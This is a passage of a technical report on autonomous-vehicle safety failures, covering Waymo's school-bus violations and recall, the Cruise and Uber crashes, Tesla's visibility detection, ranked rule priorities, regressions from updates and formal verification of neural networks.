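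The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* reports that, according to the district's police, the company refused. Stopping service then would have prevented most violations, whatever their cause, but it would have been costly for a taxi company.

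The December recall was a legal step that changed nothing in the cars, because Waymo owned all of them and had already updated their software. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said he believed the updates had improved performance to "a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025). Waymo also said the behaviour had caused no collisions.

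The recalled behaviour may explain only some of the incidents. Waymo links it to 12 citations from between 25 September and 14 November, but Fox Business reports a police count of 20 in Austin alone. At least eight citations therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not yet traced them to the recalled behaviour.

### The remote worker's answer

The incidents continued after the fix. The Austin district had confirmed 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman quotes the company as saying that it and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help a car recognise active signals but would not change which requirement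 takes priority, so Waymo apparently saw recognition as part of the problem.

In the best-described later case, on 12 January 2026, a person made the recognition error. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on a five-lane road in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance, a service in which people advise a car from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. The NTSB counts six vehicles that passed the bus, so five had human drivers.

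This was not the conflict in the recall report. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the system determined that it was in the way. The agent's answer removed the condition for applying the bus rule, so the rule could not conflict with another requirement. Ranking the bus rule above all others would not have changed what the car did.

The car had stopped before it sent its question, so its own system presumably had some evidence of a school bus. One safeguard would be to let the car proceed after a remote "No" only if its own evidence supports that answer or a second person confirms it. The car would then wait longer when the first agent was right. That delay seems minor compared with the risk of hitting a child, although a car that waits too often at harmless vans would hold up other traffic.

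The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the evidence, because the NTSB report is preliminary and the agency had not yet determined the probable cause. The report omits what the agent saw on the screen, how long the agent had to answer and how the system weighed the answer. A poor picture or a badly designed prompt could be as much to blame as the agent. The NTSB is also investigating the 25 March incident, in which a Waymo car passed a bus while children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026).

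### Did the remedy work?

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, the procedure it uses to check whether a recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that the total number of incidents is not public.

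Without that number, readers can infer little about the rate from "a majority". The faulty software was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA had identified, for example, 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 20 in nine school months after it, two thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to about 2.2. Waymo's fleet may also have driven more miles in the later period.

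Even a lower rate would not show what caused the later incidents. NHTSA's first investigation covered any passing of a stopped school bus, whereas the recall concerned cars that moved off to avoid impeding a priority vehicle. If the later incidents came from missed signals and wrong answers from remote assistance, the fix may have worked as Waymo described but been too narrow. If even one came from the conflict the recall addressed, the remedy did not fully work.

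Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is some evidence of progress, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the authorities act on it. The event that Waymo identifies as the first of its kind led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, and NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

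Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* reports that Waymo also said it would like further discussion of recall procedures for driving software that companies can update over time. Recalls are designed for an unchanging defect and a finished repair. By November 2026 the cars had probably received many more updates, so the query's investigators may have to establish which version was running in each incident.

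On 30 November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for other failures, including not staying stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. As in the school-bus cases, these cars stopped and then moved off too early, so the failures may share a cause, though the similarity does not show that they do.

#### Why the vehicle counts differ

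For the same recall of cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, the recall report lists 3,067 vehicles and the recall query lists 2,895. NHTSA had estimated 2,000 in October 2025, before Waymo supplied its count. In January 2026, NHTSA still used 3,067 in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation.

The counts of 3,067 and 2,895 may differ because Waymo retired some cars during 2026. But RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update on "all 2,895 affected vehicles" by 17 November 2025, which would instead suggest a later correction to the original count. No public document confirms either explanation. The safest reading is that Waymo recalled 3,067 cars and 2,895 are under review. Nothing indicates that the other 172 missed the update, since the recall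 report states that every affected vehicle received it.

### Ranked rules

Waymo's remedy amounts to ranking one requirement above another. Engineers can also rank all of a car's requirements in advance and have a program apply the order to any situation. Halder and colleagues, who write their requirements in signal temporal logic, place such a program within a larger procedure:

1. An ordinary planner looks for a path that meets every requirement.
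2. If it finds none, a repair program may try to correct the path.
3. If that fails too, a minimum-violation planner chooses the path whose violations are least serious according to the ranking.
4. A person or an automated checker approves the path. If they reject it, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

A car may have no path that meets every requirement because other road users have broken the rules, the requirements are too strict, or the car's assumptions are wrong. A Waymo car that wrongly concluded it was blocking a bus would be an example of the last case.

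The planner gives each path a penalty for each requirement. The penalty is zero if the path meets the requirement, and otherwise it is the size of the negative robustness value. The planner compares two paths in lexicographic order, starting with the most important requirement. It prefers the path with the lower penalty on the first requirement where the two differ, and ignores all the less important requirements.

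For the school bus, consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose the rule about remaining stopped ranks first and the rule about not impeding priority vehicles ranks second. The system predicts that staying will impede a bus for 8 seconds, while going will break the first rule once. The last column shows the main alternative to ranking, a weighted sum, with a weight of 5 for each violation of the first rule and 1 for each second of impeding.

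| Option | Violations of the bus rule | Seconds of impeding | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 8 | 5 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 8 |
| Go | 1 | 0 | 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5 |

Under the ranking, the car stays because staying has a 0 in the first position and going has a 1, so the 8 seconds are never compared. The weighted sum makes the car go, since the total is 5 for going and 8 for staying.

The engineer who chose a weight of 5 may well have meant the bus rule to be more important. But with that weight, a violation is penalised only as heavily as 5 seconds of impeding, so the car obeys the rule only if it expects to impede the bus for less time than that. A higher weight would only raise the limit, as with the penalty for the warehouse robot.

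No public document shows that Waymo used a weighted sum. The behaviour in the recall report could equally have come from a ranking in the wrong order, a hand-written exception or a preference that a network had learned.

#### Weights against rankings

Weighted sums are the most common way to set priorities in motion planning, and they are easy to build into existing programs. Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario, that people misread them, and that engineers often have to rescale quantities in different units before adding them. Tuning the weights for many requirements takes a lot of work.

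A weighted sum can't select certain compromises. Suppose three paths have penalties of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two requirements. With equal weights the totals are 10, 10 and 12, so the compromise loses, and any other weights favour one of the extreme paths even more. However, a strict ranking of the requirements would never select the compromise either, so this limit is not a reason to prefer rankings.

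Strict ranking has its own defect, because a tiny advantage on the top requirement outweighs any disadvantage on the others. Halder and colleagues give the example of two paths with costs of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), listed in order of priority. The planner chooses the first path because its cost on the top requirement is 0.001 lower, although it is far worse on the second. They therefore sort each cost into a few levels of severity. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a higher one. If two paths fall in the same level, the planner compares them on the next requirement. This makes the comparison more sensible, but the planner may now choose the path that is slightly worse on the top requirement.

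The levels also make the calculation faster. The usual method for a ranked list solves one optimisation problem per requirement and carries each answer forward as a constraint on the next, which becomes expensive. With a limited number of levels, a program can pack the whole list into a single number. In the paper's example of the broken-down vehicle, the ranking is to avoid a collision, then to make progress, then to stay in the lane. Collision has two levels, progress seven and lane-keeping four. In binary, progress needs three digits and lane-keeping two, so a program can multiply the collision level by 32, the progress level by 4 and the lane level by 1:

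| Path | Levels (collision, progress, lane) | Single number |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the vehicle and returns to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1, 4, 0 | 48 |

The vehicle chooses the option with the lowest number, and the order of the options is the same as under the ranked list. The number is a weighted sum, and it preserves the ranking because each weight is larger than the greatest possible total of everything below it. For the school bus, engineers could cap the penalty for impeding at 15 and give the bus rule a weight of 16, so that no amount of impeding would outweigh it. The weight of 5 failed because the penalty for impeding had no cap.

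Halder and colleagues used numerical experiments to test their planner, a program that compares explicit paths by their explicit penalties. An end-to-end network has no list of penalties in which an engineer could put the bus rule first. The engineer could have the network propose several paths and use the ranking to choose among them, but this helps only if at least one proposed path keeps the car in place. The engineer could also use the ranking in training, but the network would learn to follow it only approximately and might still break the bus rule at a particular bus.

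### When perception is wrong

A ranking protects against some errors but not others. In the invented example, suppose the bus is in fact loading children and the waiting car is in nobody's way, so the correct choice is to stay. Each pair of numbers below gives the system's estimates of violations of the bus rule and seconds spent impeding traffic.

| What the system believes | Stay | Go | Ranking | Weights 5 and 1 |
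|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Stay | Stay |
| The car is impeding the bus for 8 seconds | 0, 8 | 1, 0 | Stay | Go |
| The car is impeding the bus, and its signals are off | 0, 8 | 0, 0 | Go | Go |

In the second row, the ranking makes the false belief harmless, which is how Waymo's remedy should work. In the third row, the system believes that going breaks no rule, so both methods send the car past the children. The January case resembles this row, except that the car needed no belief about impeding. Once the agent had said "No", the ordinary goal of completing the trip was enough to make the car go.

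Strict ranking is awkward to apply because a car is seldom certain of what it detects. Suppose it sees a yellow vehicle and estimates a 2% chance that the vehicle's signals are active. Passing would then mean an expected 0.02 violations of the bus rule, while waiting would mean none. Under a strict ranking the car would wait even if the chance were one in a million, so it might never pass a parked yellow van. The planner by Halder and colleagues does not address this problem, because it assumes a predictable vehicle with known costs.

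Engineers could treat any chance below 1% as zero, much as the severity levels ignore tiny differences. But Peña said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. If 1,000 of those encounters were doubtful and the chance that the bus's signals were active averaged 0.5%, cars that drove on each time would commit about five violations a week. The threshold and the accuracy of the cars' estimates would therefore matter as much as the ranking. Asking a person can lower the risk if that person is more reliable than the car in doubtful cases.

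### Who sets the ranking?

Waymo sets its own ranking of requirements. Its engineers wrote the features that favour priority vehicles, and its committees decided to change the software and later to file the recall. The public learned one part of the ranking from the recall report, after the cars had broken the law. NHTSA asked Waymo when a car "may pass a stopped school bus", and who or what decides, so the agency evidently did not know the company's criteria in advance.

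Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in the lane, which is sensible when a car needs to pass a broken-down vehicle. But if a developer gave every traffic rule the same rank as lane-keeping, the car would also pass a stopped school bus whenever waiting would delay it enough. The school bus rule therefore has to rank above progress, even though lane-keeping can rank below it.

Other pairs of requirements are harder to rank. An ambulance may come up behind a car that has stopped for a school bus and has no room to pull aside. If the bus rule always ranks higher, the car blocks the ambulance until the children have boarded, but if the ambulance ranks higher, the car may drive past children who expect traffic to stand still. The better choice depends on whether anyone is in the road and how slowly the car can move, and a fixed order accounts for these conditions only if engineers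 write them into the rules.

Halder and colleagues use a total order, which forces someone to rank every pair of rules beforehand. They also discuss rulebooks, which let engineers leave some pairs unranked. Engineers then don't have to invent a ranking where the law or public opinion gives no answer, but the planner may find several acceptable paths and have no rule for choosing between them. Another approach groups rules of similar importance into classes, ranks the classes and uses weights within each class. The difficult trade-offs then depend on weights again, but a minor rule can no longer outweigh one in a higher class.

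Developers could also leave the hard cases to the person or program that approves violations in step 4. The Austin case shows a weakness of this arrangement, because the agent was asked about a fact, not asked to approve a violation, and may not have known that answering "No" would send the car past the bus. If the prompt had stated this consequence, the agent might have looked more carefully. Such a prompt would also make clear that the agent was deciding whether the car should go, and the company would have to tell its agents which requirement comes first.

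## Why do violations appear in operation that development did not show?

Before a release, engineers can check a car only in situations that they have recorded, simulated or imagined. Waymo's cars began to pull away from stopped school buses too early within days of a new release reaching most of the fleet, so the company's tests had presumably not covered the combination of bus and waiting car that led to the error. In operation, a car can meet traffic that differs from the tests or conditions it was not designed for. It can also apply a sound rule to a scene it has misperceived, or lose a correct behaviour in an update.

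Under guidance from the University of York, developers should look for such causes even when a learned component has met all its safety requirements. But the "practical guidance" section of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Identifying machine learning deviations* contains only the words "To be determined".

### Distribution shift

A network's overall error rate depends on how often it makes errors in each situation and how often each situation occurs. As an invented example, suppose a network that finds the drivable part of the road makes errors in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 30% of scenes with road works.

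| | Error rate | Share of test data | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes | 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Road works | 30% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Overall error rate | | 0.13% | 1.6% |

The overall error rate is the sum of each error rate multiplied by its share. The network is the same in both columns, but it makes about 12 times as many errors in use. If the test data contained no road works, the network could fail at all road works without changing the test result.

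Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, mention three sources of violations that development did not show. People may use a system somewhere its designers did not intend, the surroundings may change over time, or the system may change them. For a car, these might be a move to a snowier city, the arrival of electric scooters, and drivers who overtake because the car brakes so often.

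A car's own errors can also create a shift. If an imitation-trained car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, the network has few examples of how to recover because the recorded drivers seldom drove there, and its next error may be larger. Tests on stored images, such as those in the Highway Code experiment, can't reveal this because every image comes from the demonstrator's path.

Official records seldom use the term "distribution shift", so outsiders have to infer when it has occurred. A likely example is the 2023 recall of Cruise's robotaxis. In rare circumstances, the software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses that bend in the middle, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). This led to one collision, and Cruise had corrected the software on all affected cars by 25 March 2023.

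A predictor trained mainly on rigid vehicles might well treat the rear of an articulated bus as if it were fixed to the front. But Cruise gave no cause in that section of the form, and an error in hand-written tracking code could have had the same effect. To distinguish between these two explanations, engineers could count the articulated vehicles in the training data, add more, retrain the predictor and replay the collision.

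### The situation that Uber's design omitted

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018 had a flaw in how its software predicted paths, a more basic problem than unfamiliar data. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It alternated between classes such as vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to recognise that she was steadily crossing the road.

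The NTSB also found a gap in the specification: the design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crossing. More training images of people with bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have added the missing case to the design. A test suite built from the same design would probably have omitted it too. The software was only part of the explanation. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

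### Leaving the design domain without noticing

A car designed for good visibility also needs to detect when visibility has become poor. This is difficult when the car relies on cameras alone. It may recognise no vehicles in an image because the road is empty or because low sun has washed out the image. The car therefore needs a separate estimate of whether its images are still clear enough to show vehicles.

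US federal investigators are examining Tesla's version of this estimate. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, meant to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026.

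NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the second stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it recorded an estimate of 2,410,002 vehicles. The later figure is higher at least partly because it includes cars up to model year 2026.

#### What the crashes showed

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

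A warning just before impact is of little use. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to the engineering firm Exponent's analysis of another crash, which Cruise (2024) published. In that time, a car at 65 mph (29 metres per second) travels roughly 60 to 90 metres without slowing down.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and the day after it reported that crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so the other six would probably have happened anyway. NHTSA thinks the true number of crashes may be higher, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

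#### False alarms and missed warnings

Raising a detector's alert threshold makes it give fewer alerts but miss more real hazards. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poor minutes detected | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Poor minutes missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms in clear minutes | 999 | 100 |

These numbers are also invented. With the low threshold, 92% of the alerts are false, and many drivers would complain or start to ignore them. The high threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses four times as many dangerous minutes. A company that mostly hears about false alarms could easily raise the threshold too far, because drivers seldom notice a missing alert unless something goes wrong.

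NHTSA appears to be looking into this possibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency asked Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and any accompanying increase in missed detections. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In asking this, NHTSA assumes that Tesla made the change, but it has not found that the change contributed to a crash.

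The letter is also the best public indication that the degradation detector is itself a learned component. NHTSA asked for the sizes of the training, validation and test data behind two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of examples with fog, glare and airborne dust. If fog is rare in those data, distribution shift may affect both the driving network and the one that should warn of poor visibility, but this is a guess without Tesla's numbers. *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an article by the trade publication Land Line, reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

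#### Did the cars leave their design domain?

Tesla's public statements place hardly any limits on the conditions in which FSD can drive. NHTSA quotes a company post claiming that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". If Tesla's engineers designed it for all conditions, these crashes happened inside the operational design domain, and the driving was at fault as much as the warning. If their internal documents set a limit on visibility, the cars went beyond it and failed to react in time. NHTSA has asked which conditions the system can't recognise and which should make it hand over control, so Tesla's answers could settle which explanation is correct.

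Leahy and colleagues separate two problems that would look the same to a driver. A system may be outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it should work, or its internal model may represent that envelope wrongly. In the first case, a car detects thick fog and has to slow down or hand over control. In the second, it keeps driving because it has mistaken the fog for light mist. Leahy and colleagues consider existing detectors for unfamiliar input unsuited to distinguishing the two problems.

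In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed its update to the detection system or which cars had it. NHTSA has since asked for test results on photon counting and for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

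Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including the one on false detections. A Digital Trends article on a crash of 13 October still described the engineering analysis as under way and gave the same count of 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has not yet determined whether there is a defect, and it could still close the case or seek a recall.

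### A sound rule and a false picture

A robotaxi should usually move out of traffic after a minor collision, but it should stay where it is if it has run someone over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company's software chose between these responses based on who was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran someone over in San Francisco, and the software wrongly chose to move the car out of traffic.

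A pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) assembled a timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by Exponent. Times are in seconds from the Cruise car's impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the Cruise car's lane ahead of it. The car accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph. |
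| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the adjacent lane. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop on top of her. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over. |
| 5.8 | It detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

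Exponent identified the false side impact as the root cause of the second movement. The system would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but because it registered a side collision, it tried to stop in the outermost lane. Two other errors contributed. The system had the wrong position for the pedestrian, both when the vehicle hit her and while she was underneath. The vehicle was also already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map made that position count as unacceptable, so it moved to find another.

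Misclassification was not the cause here. The system recognised the pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds, but its collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that the lapses did not affect what the car did after the impact. A better pedestrian classifier alone would not have kept the car stationary.

Better use of the remaining evidence might have helped. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body resisted the motion of a wheel, which the software interpreted as a vehicle fault. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

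#### Was the rule really sound?

Koopman thinks the fault goes beyond the car's false picture of the collision. The car had recently tracked a person close by, lost her and then hit something, and it moved again within about a twentieth of a second. He argues that it should at least have needed a remote worker's approval before moving. On this view, "pull over after a side collision" was an incomplete requirement, because it made no allowance for doubt about what the car had hit. Waiting would have blocked traffic for a few minutes after minor collisions. That seems a minor drawback, but San Francisco officials had already criticised Cruise for blocking roads and emergency crews, which may have given the company a reason to prefer pulling over.

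Cruise recalled 950 units to update their collision detection software. It said the car would have stayed where it was if it had been running the updated software. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

This estimate helps explain why development had not exposed the problem. If such events happen at random, on average once every *r* miles, the chance of at least one in *m* miles is 1 − e^(−*m*/*r*). Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles, which gives a chance of about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one. Even at the higher rate, the company would more likely than not have seen no such event over that distance. A simulation could have included one only if somebody had thought of a pedestrian lying low on the ground in front of the car.

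#### What was learned and what was not

A learned component was most clearly involved before either collision, when the car accelerated with the pedestrian in its lane because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety. The law allows actions other than slowing down, so the violation is arguable, but speeding up towards her is hard to describe as a precaution.

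NHTSA had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks and two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. Those reports do not show that the same prediction model was responsible.

The system also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possible collision when planning its own path. According to Exponent, the failure to anticipate that she might return to the car's lane was a contributing factor. This looks like an omission from the planner's design, similar to Uber's, though public information does not rule out a learned cause.

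Exponent says a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the pedestrian, while Koopman points out that the Cruise car could have if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. Both statements are consistent with Exponent's calculation that the last moment to command braking was 0.78 seconds before impact, exactly when she landed in its lane. The only realistic way to avoid her was to begin slowing two seconds earlier, when the car recorded the Nissan hitting her, because waiting until she landed would have required the car to react with no delay.

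For the pullover, the recall report does not state whether the collision detection software contained a trained network, and Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted. Investigators established that the software misjudged the impact and that the map was wrong, but these records are not enough to attribute the dragging to machine learning.

### Updates that repair one behaviour and damage another

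Official records for Tesla, Cruise and Waymo describe cars that change when the company sends them new software. NHTSA asked Tesla when it had expanded its training data and which FSD releases contained each change, which is consistent with Tesla retraining the network centrally and then distributing it. In an April 2025 post reproduced by Land Line, Tesla said a trial ride service was helping it "develop & validate FSD networks". None of these records describes a car adjusting its own weights on the road, although NHTSA did not directly ask Tesla whether its cars do this.

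Central retraining lets engineers test a fixed version before they release it, but it also allows a new fault to reach the whole fleet within days. Engineers call such a fault a regression because it breaks something that worked in the old version.

#### Why retraining affects other situations

In a hand-written program, an engineer can often change the branch for overhead signs and leave the branch for lorries alone. A network uses many of the same weights for both. A model with just two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose a car brakes when its score exceeds 0.5, and

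score = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

where *a* is 1 if there is a large pale shape ahead and *b* is 1 if the shape reaches down to the road. At first *w*₁ is 0.6 and *w*₂ is 0.1. The car brakes for a lorry standing across the road, as it should, but also for pale signs above the road. The engineers retrain it to drive on under signs.

| Situation | Before | Retrained on signs only | Retrained on signs and lorries |
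|---|---|---|---|
| Weights *w*₁, *w*₂ | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| Pale sign (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) | 0.6, brakes | 0.2, drives on | 0.2, drives on |
| Pale lorry (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 0.7, brakes | 0.3, drives on | 0.7, brakes |

Training on signs alone lowers *w*₁ and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because *b* is zero in every example. This removes the false braking, but also the braking for lorries. If the engineers include lorries in the new training data, the network learns to rely on *b* instead and responds correctly to both signs and lorries.

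The same effect has a general form. A small training step of size η that reduces the loss in situation A changes the loss in situation B by approximately

−η *g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ

where *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ list how fast each loss rises as each weight increases. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the product. If it is positive, improving A also improves B. If it is negative, B gets worse. In the example, the sign requires a lower *w*₁ and the lorry a higher one, so the product is negative.

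Engineers can protect old behaviour by mixing old examples into the new training data and rerunning old tests on every version. Both precautions cover only situations that someone has saved as examples or tests. If the old network always braked for the lorry and no engineer had a reason to examine that case, nobody would have added it to the data.

#### Documented regressions

A well-documented recent case is Waymo's August 2025 software release, in which changed predictions led some cars to leave stopped school buses too early. Waymo has not said whether the update involved retraining, so shared weights are a possible but unconfirmed explanation. A hand-written change to the predictions could have had the same result, because other parts of the software depend on them.

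Regressions can also have ordinary causes. InsideEVs reported that in October 2021 Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its FSD test software less than a day after releasing it, following complaints about false collision warnings. Musk attributed the problem to an interaction between FSD and the car's power-saving mode. Drivers noticed these warnings at once, but a regression that makes a car miss a rare hazard could remain in the fleet for months.

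Tesla evidently monitors for regressions. NHTSA found the term used frequently as a metric in the company's internal documents and asked how Tesla defines it, whether the definition has changed and how versions compare in poor visibility. The definition matters because an overall count can improve while one important behaviour gets worse. If an update removes 50 cases of needless braking but adds two failures to detect a lorry, total errors fall by 48, but few people would consider the new version safer.

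Systems that learn during operation would be even harder to check, because their behaviour could change after the last test. Leahy and colleagues suggest that such a system should assess whether what it has learned invalidates its original verification, and warn its users if so. More ambitiously, it might run new simulations and update the verification on its own, but engineers would then have to verify the component that does this.

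## What can proof and testing establish before release?

Tests cover only the situations that somebody chose, so they can miss faults that occur in other situations. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but engineers first have to write down exactly which inputs the requirement applies to.

### Proving a property for every input

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a set of inputs, and tries to prove that the network's output has a required property for every input in the set. It may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input for which the property fails) or run out of time.

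A very small network shows how this works:

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*), with *x* between 0 and 1

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network built from ReLUs takes an input *x* and must never produce an output *y* above 0.6. Testing a thousand values of *x* would reveal no violation, but it would leave infinitely many values between them untested.

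The simplest proof method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each part in turn. Both *x* − 0.5 and 0.5 − *x* lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5, and *y* lies between 0 and 1. This result neither proves nor refutes the requirement, because *y* could reach 1 only if *x* were 1 in the first ReLU and 0 in the second. The method does not account for both ReLUs containing the same *x*.

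Splitting the inputs at *x* = 0.5 solves the problem:

| Range of *x* | First ReLU | Second ReLU | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

Every possible *x* falls in one of the two halves, and *y* is at most 0.5 in both, so the requirement holds. If the limit were 0.4, the verifier could report *x* = 0 as a counterexample, because *y* is 0.5 there.

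Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks because each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

A better bound can reduce the need to split. Over the range −0.5 to 0.5, the straight line 0.5*z* + 0.25 never falls below ReLU(*z*). Replacing each ReLU with this line gives upper bounds of 0.5*x* for the first and 0.5 − 0.5*x* for the second. Adding these bounds cancels *x* and shows that *y* is at most 0.5, without any splitting. The most successful verifiers pass linear bounds like these through the network and split only where the bounds are too loose.

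### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early use of this method was on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its designers had computed a large table of advice for each encounter, and engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table using much less memory. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a verifier called Reluplex and used it to check ten properties of these networks.

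Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft and returns five scores, one for each piece of advice. The lowest score determines the advice. Reluplex proved that the networks the researchers checked do not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When the aircraft are far apart in height and the earlier advice was to turn slightly left, the network should repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

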